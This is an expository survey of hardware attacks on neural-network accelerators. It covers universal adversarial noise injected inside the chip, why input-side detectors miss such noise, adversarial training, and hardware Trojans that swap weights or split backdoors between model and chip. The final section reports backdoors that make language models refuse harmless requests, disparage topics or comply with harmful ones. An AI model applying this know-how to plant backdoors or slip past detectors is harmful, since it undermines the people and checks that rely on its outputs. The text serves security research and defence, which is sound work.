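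A classifier with two labels, A and B, and a flat boundary shows why this might happen. A pattern that pushes images from A towards B can make the classifier label many A images as B, but it only pushes B images further into B's region.

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found a related effect inside the network. They converted a layer's outputs into shares p that add up to 1 and computed the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few outputs dominate. In the deep layers, entropy was much lower for noisy images than for clean ones, and close to that of the noise pattern alone. They concluded that the pattern's features outweigh the image's.

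An attacker could therefore run an untargeted pattern on a copy of the model to learn which mistakes to expect, but could not choose them. Whether this works depends on how the attacker computes the pattern. Wang and colleagues optimised theirs to disrupt the model's internal representation of the image, and no wrong answer was consistently the most common.

Forcing a chosen answer is harder but often possible when the attacker knows the model. Sun and colleagues computed patterns for randomly selected target labels on seven convolutional networks, with a noise limit of 10. On average, 79.4% of images from other classes received the chosen label. The rate was 58% on GoogLeNet and 99.7% on a network that classifies sign-language letters. On ResNet-50, the rate rose from 27% with a limit of 5 to 71% with 10 and 91% with 15.

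Each such pattern forces one label, so an attacker must store a second pattern to target a second label. For models that reply in text, spoiling the answer achieves much less than making the model output the attacker's own message. *VisInject* (2026) therefore scores the two outcomes separately, over 6,615 pairs of responses.

### What changes inside the chip

Before noise on a printed sign or in an image file reaches the model, a lens can blur it, lighting can change its strength, and compression and resizing can alter its fine detail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the average fooling rate on known models from 95.9% to 80.1%, and the rate on ResNet-152 from 92.9% to 53.7%. Networks that clean the input reduced the average further, to between 40% and 51%. A pattern injected inside the accelerator enters after all these steps, so they don't weaken it.

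Researchers usually keep noise weak so that people won't see it, but that reason doesn't apply inside an accelerator, where nobody normally looks at the data. The jump from 71% to 91% on ResNet-50 shows what an attacker could gain from slightly stronger noise. The stronger noise might not need more storage, because five bits per value can represent every whole number from −15 to 15.

The pattern has to fit the data in the exact form the accelerator receives. Zhang, Bai and Huang attacked some models that take images of 224 by 224 pixels and others that take 384 by 384, so they resized the pattern to match.

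The scale of the noise matters just as much. Host software often subtracts an average from the pixel values and divides by their typical spread before sending them to the chip. If the spread is 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 10 out of 255, or 0.039, has to be scaled up to 0.17. If the chip adds only 0.039 to the rescaled image, this has the same effect as noise of just over 2 out of 255 in the original, which is weaker than any limit in these tests. Accelerators that work with whole numbers apply another scale factor that the attacker has to match.

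A pattern in read-only memory is also fixed for the life of the chip, while the owner can retrain or replace the model at any time. A pattern that the attacker computed for a known model then has to work on an unknown one, so the lower rates in the table apply. This is less of a problem for malware, which can bring a new pattern.

### Training the model to withstand the noise

Adversarial training changes the model f to try to make f(x + v) give the same answer as f(x) for any small v. This can work even if every check on the input x fails, because the model processes the noise wherever it is added. The chip must otherwise run the retrained model correctly.

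An early attempt to train a network to resist these patterns was disappointing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten patterns for one network, trained it further on a mixture of clean and noisy images, and then computed a new pattern against the retrained network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round. The network had learned to resist the patterns it had seen, but new ones still fooled it on most images.

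Shafahi and colleagues update the pattern throughout training:

min over w, max over ‖v‖ ≤ ε, of (1/N) Σ l(w, xᵢ + v).

Training alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce the error and adjusting the noise pattern to increase it, which roughly doubles the training time. The tests used AlexNet with a noise limit of 10, and a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8. A new pattern was computed against each finished network, so the accuracies below account for an attacker who has the retrained model.

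| Network and training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under universal noise |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet, against universal noise | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| CIFAR-10 network, ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 network, against noise made for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-10 network, against universal noise | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Training a model against noise made for each image also protects it against universal noise, since an attacker who can choose noise for each image could choose the same pattern every time. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) called this training "surprisingly effective" against universal noise, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images more than necessary. Training only against universal noise is an easier problem. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*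 (2021) trained with a separate pattern for each class, and universal noise then lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.1 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues repair a finished model instead of training a new one. They alter clean images until a deep layer shows the low entropy typical of universal noise, then train the model to label these images correctly. This takes about 19 minutes on average and uses no more than 5% of the training images. The noise's success rate at forcing a chosen label fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while ordinary accuracy fell by about 2 points. TRADES, an established form of adversarial training, reduced the success rate to 2.2% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 11 points. Under noise, the TRADES models were more accurate than the repaired ones, at 81.6% compared with 69.3%.

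The 2.8% success rate is for patterns computed before the repair, as a pattern already fixed in a chip would be. When Sun and colleagues computed new patterns against six of the repaired models, the success rate rose to 23.6% on average and 40.9% on the most vulnerable model.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images and helps only while the trigger is on. The retrained AlexNet loses 6.9 points on clean images and gains 38.1 on noisy ones, so its overall accuracy improves only if noise affects more than about 15% of images. For the CIFAR-10 network trained against universal noise, the threshold is about 2%. A careful attacker would stay far below either threshold, so the case for adversarial training depends on how much harm a few well-timed errors could do.

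These defence results all come from convolutional classifiers, and Sun and colleagues leave transformers to future work. The defence also depends on the noise limit used in training, which an attacker has little reason to respect. A ResNet-50 that they repaired with a limit of 10 kept 61.7% accuracy under noise of that strength, but only 36.4% under noise with a limit of 15.

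## Why does a detector at the input miss the noise?

An input-side detector reads only the image, before the accelerator processes it. It gives the image x a score D(x) and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold t. The accelerator then adds noise v and computes f(x + v). D(x) does not depend on v, so the score is the same whether or not the chip adds noise.

### The independence argument

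The chance of an alarm is therefore the same with the attack on or off:

P(alarm | attack on) = P(D(x) > t) = P(alarm | attack off).

The last term is the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that the detector flags by mistake. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 frames in a recording of 1,000 clean ones, give or take 7 by chance. If someone replays the recording with the attack switched on, the detector flags the same frames, because it reads the same images.

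Researchers often rate detectors by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. When the accelerator adds the noise, attacked and clean images have the same distribution of scores, so the AUC is 0.5, even for a detector that reaches 0.99 on images that already contain noise.

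An alarm from the input detector is also no evidence of an attack inside the accelerator. Suppose an attacker adds noise to one frame in 1,000. If the noise were in the image, and the detector caught 95% of noisy images with 5% false alarms, an alarm would raise the probability of an attack on that frame from 0.1% to 1.9%. If the attacker adds the noise after the input check, the probability stays at 0.1%.

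A larger network or more training data would not help, because they can only make D a better function of x, and x contains no trace of v. Averaging over many frames could expose the extra multiplications of noise interleaving, but it would not help D, because the injected noise does not change x at all. Noise added inside the accelerator only has to mislead the classifier, whereas noise added to the image must also avoid pushing D above t, which usually means it has to be weaker.

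### Time of check and time of use

Security researchers call this kind of gap "time of check to time of use". In the textbook example, a program with administrator rights checks whether a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, even though its check of the original file was correct.

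When noise is injected inside the accelerator, the detector checks one version of the frame and the accelerator uses another. This is easier for the attacker than the file example, where the user has to make the switch in a tiny fraction of a second and may need many attempts. Malicious logic in an accelerator handles every frame after the check, so it doesn't need precise timing or repeated attempts.

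Programmers usually fix the file problem by opening the file first and then checking the open file, so that both steps refer to the same object. The equivalent here would be to check the numbers that enter the MACs, but on most designs only the accelerator has those. The host could instead compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the frame when the detector reads it, then check the data in memory against that fingerprint just before the accelerator fetches them. This would expose tampering in the memory region the accelerator reads, but not changes the accelerator makes after fetching.

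### A defence designed for universal noise

Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, presented what they call the first dedicated defence against universal noise. The defence combines a network that removes noise with a detector that decides whether to use the cleaned picture.

The cleaning network, R, takes in a picture and outputs another of the same size. Akhtar and colleagues placed R in front of a trained classifier, kept the classifier's weights fixed, and trained R until the classifier gave R's outputs the same labels as the clean originals. About half of the 200,000 training pictures contained noise. Computing universal noise patterns was slow, so for each network and type of noise limit the team computed 20 for training and randomly mixed them to produce a set of 250.

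The detector examines what R removed, x − R(x). It converts this difference to greyscale and applies the discrete cosine transform, which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns. A simple classifier then uses the strength of each wave to decide whether x contained noise. The main classifier receives R(x) if it did and x otherwise, because applying R to a clean picture sometimes lowered accuracy by 1 to 2%.

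Akhtar and colleagues tested the detector on 10,000 new images, adding noise from five new patterns to about half of them. It classified 81.2% to 98.6% of the images correctly, depending on the network and the type of noise. It did worst on GoogLeNet, when the training and test patterns followed different kinds of limit. GoogLeNet's patterns in that test had an average length of about 2,400, compared with 2,850 for the other two networks, so the detector had a weaker signal to detect. With both parts of the defence in place, the classifiers kept 85.9% to 97.5% of their accuracy on clean images. This is a good result, since every pattern changed at least 80% of labels on an undefended network.

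Noise added at the image source passes through R before it reaches f, so the defended system computes f(R(x + v)). If the accelerator adds the noise after R has run, the system computes f(R(x) + v) for the frames that the detector flags and f(x + v) for the rest. R can't remove this noise because it wasn't in the image when R ran.

The detector's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as a coin toss. On a test set that is half noisy, accuracy is the average of the share of noisy images the detector flags and the share of clean images it passes. If the detector receives only the clean version of every image, it flags both groups at the same rate, so the two shares add up to 1 and their average is one half.

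The exception is when R runs on the accelerator, joined to the classifier as a single network. Noise added at that network's first layer would pass through R, and the chip would compute f(R(x + v)) after all. An engineer would have good reason to run R there because of the computation it needs. Akhtar and colleagues describe R as extra layers in front of the classifier, including ten convolutions with 64 channels at full resolution. If these use 3-by-3 filters, like the rest of R, the whole of R takes about 19 billion multiply-accumulates per image, compared with 15.5 billion for VGG-16. In the tests, running every image through R kept 81.2% to 97.1% of the accuracy on clean images.

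Sadi and colleagues argue that their attack evades this defence. That is true if R runs before the accelerator, but probably not if the accelerator runs R and the classifier together. Even then, the protection depends on keeping R secret. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows R can compute stronger noise against the joined network. They rely on the detector to catch that noise, but a detector that reads the clean frame on the host could not catch it.

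### The same reasoning with a stronger detector

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test images in batches instead of one at a time. They compare each new batch with a reference set of clean images, using the features that the classifier computes in its second-to-last layer. One statistic measures how widely the features spread:

V = (average similarity of an image to itself) − (average similarity between different images).

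The test squares the difference between V for the new batch and V for the reference set. A second statistic measures how much each image's features vary when the test adds slight random noise to the image several times. Adversarial images tend to lie close to a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

To set the alarm threshold, the test pools the two sets of images, shuffles them into new groups many times, and recalculates the combined statistic each time. It raises an alarm if the statistic for the original sets exceeds 95% of the recalculated values.

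On small photographs, with noise of at most 4 out of 255 and batches of 50, the test flagged every fully adversarial batch. It flagged 90% of batches in which 60% of the images were clean, and 35% of batches in which 80% were clean. It also flagged 3.8% of entirely clean batches. Ten images were enough to detect a fully adversarial batch every time.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that if a batch is entirely clean, the chance of an alarm is at most the chosen level, here 5%, which limits false alarms in normal use. But when the accelerator adds the noise, an input-side version of the test reads only clean batches, so its chance of detecting the attack is also at most 5% per batch. Larger batches normally push detection towards 100%, but here they can't raise that limit. In 1,000 frames, or 20 batches of 50, the test would raise at most one alarm on average, with or without an attack.

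Detectors that score single images do no better. *AEGIS* (2026) describes one for vision sensors with an average AUC of 0.918 across five types of attack. If it scored only the clean frames, its AUC would also be 0.5.

### Noise that enters at the camera

Input-side detectors have a better chance against attacks that add noise much earlier, because the noise is already in the frame when the host receives it.

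In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) changed the light falling on an object. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a light that flickers too fast for people to notice leaves bright and dark stripes in the recorded frame. By controlling the flicker, the team made a classifier give a label of their choice in up to 84% of attempts.

*CamPI* (2026) describes how to produce stripes by sending a signal into the camera's power supply. In simulations where the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the attack changed an average of 96.8% of labels across seven classifiers. The signal produced patterns in all six commercial cameras tested, and optimised signals also disrupted recognition in physical experiments. Filtering the power supply is one suggested countermeasure.

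The link from the image sensor to the processor is vulnerable too. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) disturbed this link with electromagnetic interference in eight camera systems, from up to 30 cm away. The Raspberry Pi, a small computer they studied closely, discards any row that arrives with transmission errors. The sensor's rows alternate between blue-green and green-red filters, so one missing row makes the processor assign the wrong colours to the rows below it. A single band of false colour could hide, create or alter objects, with a success rate of up to 98.5%. The errors also filled the computer's log, so a defender could monitor the log as well as the picture. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks* reports that interference with the sensor's analog circuits also survives image processing and misleads object detectors.

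The attack most similar to the accelerator attack takes place on the camera cable. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, put a small Linux computer between a USB camera and the host. The computer appears to the host as an ordinary camera and adds a universal pattern to each frame. To measure the effect, they added a pattern with a noise limit of 8 to frames from a driving simulator. On the map they used to compute the pattern, a YOLO detector reported an average of 346 objects. On six other maps, the average was between 25 and 100. At most 11% of the reported boxes matched those from clean frames.

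A check inside the camera would miss this attack, just as a check on the host misses noise from the accelerator, because each check reads the data before the noise is added. The table shows which checks read data that contains the noise.

| Where the noise enters | Example | Check inside the camera | Check on the host when the frame arrives | Check of the memory that the accelerator reads | Check of the accelerator's own copy |
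|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | Sayles and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera's power supply | *CamPI* | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera cable | Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Host memory | Tampered code, in the simulation by Sadi and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accelerator | Malicious fetching logic, which Sadi and colleagues propose but did not build | No | No | No | Yes |

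"Yes" means only that a check could detect the noise. A detector trained on universal noise might miss stripes or bands of false colour. The "Yes" for host memory also depends on the check reading the exact region the accelerator fetches, at the moment it fetches it. A check of the original frame elsewhere in memory would miss the noise because that copy is clean.

### When the argument does not apply

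The argument assumes that the detector reads a clean copy of the frame. Many detectors are neural networks, so a designer may run the detector on the same accelerator as the classifier. If the chip adds noise to the input of every network it runs, the detector computes D(x + v) and may work about as well as it does on ordinary noisy images. Sadi and colleagues simulated the attack by tampering with the convolution routine, so a detector that used the same routine might well have received the noise too.

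A defender can't count on this, because malicious logic may act on some runs and not others, and a compromised chip that runs the detector also controls the detector's score. If the detector expects images of a different size or scale, the noise pattern may also not fit its input.

Whether the test by Zhou and colleagues can detect the noise depends on where the features come from. If a trusted processor computes them from the clean frame, the 5% cap applies. If the host reads them from the same accelerator run that produced the label, they carry the effect of the noise, and the test could detect it. In that case, the reference features must come from a trusted processor, or from the accelerator while the trigger is off. If the defender collected them with the noise already on, the reference set and the new batch would both be noisy and might look alike. The published experiments used noise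 computed for each image, so it is less clear how well the method would detect one fixed pattern.

Some detectors look at the answer as well as the image. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network to judge the classifier's label. Their score is

A(x) = 1 − (probability that the second network gives to the classifier's label).

If the second network runs on trusted hardware and reads the clean frame, while the classifier runs on a compromised accelerator, the score depends on v because the label comes from f(x + v). If the noise changes the label from "dog" to "lorry", the second network still receives a clean picture of a dog and should give "lorry" a low probability. This could make the detector more effective than in its published tests, where both networks received the same noisy image. Nobody seems to have tested this setup against noise from an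 accelerator. It also takes about as much computation as running the model twice, since the second network starts as a copy of the first.

The formula for the alarm rate assumes that attacked frames are otherwise typical, but the trigger can make them atypical. Suppose the noise comes on only at night, and the detector has a false alarm rate of 10% at night and 4% by day. Attacked frames would raise more alarms than average, and the AUC could exceed 0.5. But the detector would be responding to darkness, and the same frames would raise the same alarms without an attack.

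In a moving car, noise that leaves the current frame unchanged can still affect later ones. If a wrong label makes the car swerve, the camera soon records an unusual view, and a detector may flag it. That alarm may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent the mistake.

### Detectors also fail when the noise is in the image

Even if the detector is moved to where it can read the noise, an attacker who knows how it works can often design noise that passes it. This older problem is separate from the detector's placement, since even a perfect detector would miss the noise if it read only the clean frame.

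Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers and bypassed all of them. For each method, they added the detector to the attack's objective, so that the attack optimised the noise to fool both the classifier and the detector. They concluded that adversarial images need not have the properties that researchers had thought typical of them.

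*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to be suspicious of such detectors. Suppose a detector passes every clean image x and flags every image within a distance ε of x that the classifier gets wrong. You could use it to build a new classifier that resists noise up to ε/2. Given a possibly noisy image z, the new classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector passes, and returns the original classifier's label for that image. If z is within ε/2 of a clean image x, the search must succeed because x is one of the candidates. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector would have flagged it if its label were wrong.

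The search would take far too long to run, but the result is a useful check on published claims. A detector that withstood all noise up to 8 out of 255 would imply a classifier that withstands noise up to 4 out of 255. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The high detection rates of Akhtar and colleagues are easier to believe, because their detector only had to recognise universal patterns from one known method, whereas the proof requires a detector that withstands any noise within the limit.

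Recent detectors do better against attackers who adapt, but the results are mixed. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested detectors with thresholds set for about 5% false alarms. Adaptive attacks that could change each pixel by at most 8 got past four older kinds of detector 97% to 100% of the time, and past the new one 51% to 58% of the time. When the attack limited the total length of the noise instead of the change to each pixel, it got past the new detector about 95% of the time on two of the three image collections. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) similarly found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed some defences against adversarial patches, which alter one area of an image, while other defences held up fairly well.

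Testing images in batches helps the defender. The test by Zhou and colleagues flagged 81.8% of fully adversarial batches of 10 images and 99.8% of those of 20, even when the noise was designed to evade it. But the test needs several noisy images close together, and an attacker who adds noise to one frame in a thousand would leave at most one or two in a typical batch.

Commercial models are also still vulnerable. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed noise on public versions of CLIP and used it against commercial models that read images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept explicit images, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. They used only basic methods and described robustness to such noise as "still largely unsolved".

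Adaptive attacks work because the attacker knows the detector when computing the noise. If a defender later adds a detector at a point where it can read the noise, an attacker who fixed the pattern in read-only memory cannot recompute it to evade that detector.

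## What else can malicious logic in an accelerator change?

A classifier's answer depends on the image, the weights, the values passed from layer to layer and the logits at the end. All of these go through the accelerator, and researchers have designed Trojans that change each of them. Most need far less stored data than a noise pattern, and several let the attacker choose which wrong answer the classifier gives. But the attacker has to know the model and sometimes edit it too.

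For most layers, the calculation comes down to

H(l) = ReLU(W(l) · H(l − 1)),

where W(l) holds the weights of layer l, H(0) is the image, and the last H, usually without ReLU, holds the logits. Noise injection changes H(0).

### Replacing the picture

Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019), in *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, also attacked H(0), but replaced the picture instead of adding noise to it. Their Trojan, the Input Interception Attack, stores a picture the attacker has chosen. When it activates, it passes the stored picture to the network in place of the user's next one, then resets itself.

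The trigger uses values from the middle of the network. Earlier proposals relied on a special trigger image, but an attacker can't be sure that anyone will show the chip that image. Odetola and colleagues instead ran 100 validation images through the network and recorded the values in one of its later layers. They chose ranges between three and four standard deviations from the average, such as 1,833 to 1,943, because values there were rare but did occur. Out of 1,000 images, 20 set off the Trojan.

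A 2% trigger rate is high for a Trojan. If images set it off independently, a test with 100 images would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of activating it at least once. But accuracy would fall by only about two points, which a tester could easily overlook without checking each image separately. The team suggests that the model's owner randomly rescale the validation images before sending them to the chip designer. The trigger would then be harder to design, because the designer couldn't learn which values are rare in normal use.

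The Trojan increased the number of lookup tables by 0.9% in an accelerator for handwritten digits and by 2.1% in one for CIFAR-10. Running time rose by less than 0.03%. The paper does not report how often the replacement led to a wrong label. An attacker who has the model knows which label the stored picture will get, but not which of the user's pictures it will replace. In a video with 30 frames per second, the wrong picture would last one frame, and software that tracks objects across frames might ignore it.

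### Swapping 30 weights

Designers usually finish an accelerator before anyone has trained the models it will run, so they can't build in malicious weights for those models. Warnecke and colleagues therefore designed a Trojan that stays dormant until someone loads it with weights. The attacker first gets the Trojan into the accelerator's design. Once the chip is in use, the attacker extracts the model from a device, works out which weights to change, and sends the new values to the Trojan. In a car, the attacker could do this last step through a remote update or during a workshop visit.

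The researchers tested the Trojan in a commercial Xilinx accelerator design, on a board with a reconfigurable chip. The model was a version of VGG-16 that recognises German traffic signs. The backdoor makes the model read a stop sign as a right-of-way sign when the stop sign carries a special pattern. The pattern covered 50 by 50 pixels of a 200-by-200-pixel picture, or 6.25%.

Since an accelerator has little memory to spare, the backdoor must change as few weights as possible. If θ stands for the original weights, δ for the changes and T for the pattern, the attacker needs a δ with few non-zero entries such that, for pictures x of stop signs,

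f(x; θ + δ) = stop, and f(x + T; θ + δ) = right of way.

The team took 30 photographs of stop signs in their own city and retrained only the last layer, with a penalty for changing weights. They didn't need the original training data.

The choice of penalty mattered because of quantisation, which rounds the weights to 8-bit whole numbers before the accelerator uses them. When the penalty counted only how many weights changed, two changes were enough for a 90% success rate in software, but they were large. Quantisation spreads its 256 levels evenly between the smallest and largest weights, so one unusually large weight moves all the levels. After quantisation, 43,739 weights differed from the originals, far too many for a small Trojan to store. A penalty on the total size of the changes led to seven smaller changes, and no other weights differed after quantisation.

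Seven changes worked less well on the board, so the team tried up to 100. The success rate levelled off at about 83% after 40 changes. The team chose 30, which gave 78.15%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as for the quantised original. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and added no clock cycles.

The paper gives the 30 weights as 0.069% of the model's parameters, but this seems to be their share of the last layer alone. That layer connects 1,024 units to outputs for 43 kinds of sign, so it has about 44,000 weights. The convolutions in VGG-16 have more than 14 million, so 30 weights are much less than 0.069% of the whole network.

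### Why the stored model passes its checks

Weights reach the accelerator in pieces, and the data doesn't identify the model or layer they belong to, so the Trojan recognises the right transfer by its memory address. It substitutes its own values as the weights enter the chip's internal buffer, and the accelerator then does its arithmetic correctly using those values.

The model file hasn't changed, so its cryptographic fingerprint still matches, and a backdoor scanner examines a clean model. Running the file on a trusted computer gives the right answers, even for stop signs with the pattern. An accuracy test on the compromised chip also gives the expected 94% if the test uses ordinary signs. The wrong labels appear only when someone shows the compromised chip a stop sign with the pattern, which only the attacker knows.

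A defender may be able to catch the Trojan without knowing the pattern. The Trojan swaps the 30 weights on every run, whatever the picture shows, so some scores may be slightly off even when the label is right. Whole-number arithmetic is exactly repeatable, so a defender could compare the chip's scores for ordinary signs with those from the same quantised model in trusted software. Warnecke and colleagues recommend comparing many outputs this way, although they note that it wouldn't reveal the backdoor's pattern. The comparison would not detect noise injection while the noise is off, because the chip's scores are then exactly right.

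Their demonstration is strong evidence because the Trojan ran on real hardware, inside a commercial design. But the team loaded the malicious weights by reprogramming the reconfigurable chip, and did not build or test the update mechanism that a chip with a fixed circuit would need.

Updating the model doesn't necessarily stop the attack. When the team trained three networks further on new data, the backdoors still worked about 90% of the time in most of the software tests. Changing the order in which weights are sent to the accelerator would be more effective, because the Trojan could no longer insert its values in the right place. This would prevent the attack but wouldn't reveal that the chip contains a Trojan.

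### Making a model slowly worse

Some attackers may only want the model to fail. Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues, in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, designed six Trojans that tamper with weights so that accuracy declines over time. To choose the weights, they computed how strongly each one affects the network's error L. For a small change Δw,

ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) · Δw.

If the derivative ∂L/∂w is 2 for one weight and 0.02 for another, the same small change affects the loss about a hundred times as much when made to the first weight. An attacker can therefore do a lot of harm by altering only the few weights whose derivatives are largest in magnitude.

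The team ran the Trojans on a reconfigurable chip with an accelerator for LeNet-5, a small network for recognising digits. In the worst case, accuracy fell to 15.2%, not much better than guessing among ten digits. The largest drop was 83.6 percentage points. The Trojans added at most 136 lookup tables (about 0.30%) and less than 0.025 watts of power.

IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses the New Frontier of ML Hardware Security*, an article about the study, argues that gradual decline is harder to notice than a backdoor or a sudden failure because the accelerator still seems to work. This is plausible while the decline is small, since a car maker whose sign recognition got slightly worse in November might attribute the change to the weather.

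But the decline is easy to detect by running a stored set of test pictures on the same chip every month, unless the Trojan can distinguish a test from normal use. A fixed model on a working digital chip should normally give the same answers to the same pictures, however old the chip is. It is also unclear how well the attack would work on larger networks, where a few weights may matter less. The ranking is useful to defenders too, since it identifies the weights that most need protection.

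### Changing values between layers

The attack most similar to noise injection came three years before it. Clements and Lao added a stored perturbation p to the values H(l) inside the network. If F stands for all the layers after layer l, the attacker looks for a p such that

F(H(l) + p) = the attacker's chosen label.

They adapted a method for making adversarial images that changes as few values as possible, because every value the Trojan alters needs extra circuitry. In seven-layer networks that read handwritten digits, altering an average of 0.03% of the neurons in the fifth hidden layer was enough to give one selected image the attacker's label without changing the network's answers on the test data. They give the example of an attacker who makes a diagnostic device misdiagnose selected patients in order to profit from sales of a drug.

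A perturbation inside the network can act close to the output, where few layers remain to dilute it. But it is specific to one model. Noise added to pictures can carry over to other networks because they all take pictures as input, whereas the 500th value in the fifth layer of one network has no particular relation to the 500th value in the fifth layer of another. The attacker therefore needs the model's architecture and weights. This Trojan also reacts to only one image.

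### Splitting a backdoor between the model and the chip

Recognising a trigger in hardware takes circuitry, especially if the trigger is a pattern that can appear in many different pictures. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to recognise the trigger instead. The attack edits one neuron in the first layer so that it looks only at a small patch of the picture and responds strongly to a square of 3 by 3 pixels with the right values there. A small circuit in the accelerator checks whether that neuron's output is above a threshold and, if it is, raises the logit of the attacker's chosen class above all the others.

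Each half has little effect without the other. On a trusted chip, the edited neuron still responds to the square, but its response barely changes the label. With an unedited model, the circuit normally has nothing to react to. An ordinary backdoored model would not have worked in place of the edited one. When Amgain and colleagues tried one, no single neuron clearly separated pictures with the pattern from those without it, so the circuit would have had to monitor many neurons at once.

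They also tested a version with three edited neurons in three randomly chosen layers, which is harder to find by inspecting the first layer. The table covers both versions on the network designs LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. An attack succeeds when the network gives a picture with the square the attacker's label.

| Pictures | Success without the Trojan | Success with the Trojan | Largest loss of accuracy on clean pictures |
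|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1% | 100% | 0.4 points |
| Traffic signs | 0.2% or less | 96.8% to 100% | 1.0 point |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6% or less | 93.6% to 100% | 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 93.0% to 100% | 2.8 points |

The version with one neuron always reached 100%. Clean accuracy was the same with and without the Trojan, so the small losses come from editing the model. A careful owner could notice a loss of 2.8 points but might attribute it to quantisation, which lowered the accuracy of Warnecke and colleagues' traffic-sign network by about three points without any attack.

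Unlike the weight-swapping Trojan, HAMLOCK gives a defender something to check, because the model's weights differ from the originals. An owner who trained the model and can read the weights back from the device could compare the two sets. But reading them back is often impossible once they are inside a chip, and the comparison doesn't help an owner who downloaded a model that someone had already edited.

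Amgain and colleagues estimated the circuit's size by synthesising it, which means using design software to turn its description into gates. They used a gate library for 45-nanometre chips and did not manufacture the circuit. The version that monitors three neurons takes up 100 square micrometres, and the version that monitors one takes up 71.

| Accelerator for | Added area | Added power |
|---|---|---|
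| VGG-16 | 0.08% to 0.10% | 1.14% to 3.39% |
| LeNet | 0.05% to 0.06% | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | less than 0.01% | 0.01% or less |

The circuit is the same size in every row, so the percentages mostly reflect the size of the accelerator around it. The compact VGG-16 accelerator uses only 0.7 milliwatts, so the circuit's 0.024 milliwatts is a relatively large share. The paper's headline figure of 0.01% is therefore at the favourable end of the range. Amgain and colleagues did not test for hardware Trojans because they considered differences this small undetectable.

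The circuit can also require more than one sign before it attacks. In a test that required two different squares in the same picture, the attack never worked with only one square and worked every time with both. A simple counter could delay the attack until a car has driven a certain distance. Ahmed and colleagues, whose Trojan also changes the logits, did run theirs on a physical board.

### Language models

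Raising one logit is enough to change a label, but not to produce a sentence. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so raising the same token's score at every step would just repeat that token. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, a November 2026 paper by some of the HAMLOCK researchers, adapts HAMLOCK to text. In this version, the edited model contains both a signal for the trigger and the attacker's response, and the chip connects the two.

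To detect the trigger, the circuit makes at most eight comparisons between pairs of values in one layer, such as whether value a is larger than value b. It treats the trigger as present only if every comparison gives the required result. If each comparison did so half the time on ordinary text, independently of the others, all eight would match by chance once in 256 tokens. The researchers chose comparisons that complement each other and edited the model to make the differences clearer. On new prompts, the circuit detected 98% to 100% of triggers and wrongly detected one in 0.7% to 1.7% of clean prompts.

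The circuit then overwrites a few values in later layers with numbers outside their normal range. With the edited weights, this unusual combination triggers the start of the attacker's reply, and the model writes the rest without further interference from the chip. On trusted hardware the combination should almost never occur, so the model does not produce the reply.

The researchers tried to make the model refuse harmless requests, speak badly of a topic, or comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

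| Goal | Models | Success without the Trojan | Success with the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-2-7B | 3.3% and 9.4% | 99.9% and 99.7% |
| Speak badly of a topic | GPT-2 XL, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-2-7B | 0.5% to 3.4% | 90.1% to 96.7% |
| Comply with harmful requests | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-2-7B | 3.1% and 0% | 82.4% and 82.0% |

The best result for triggers in prompts is 99.5% in the abstract but 99.9% in the paper's results. Two larger models were also vulnerable, with success rates of 78% to 96% on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 69% to 93% on a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

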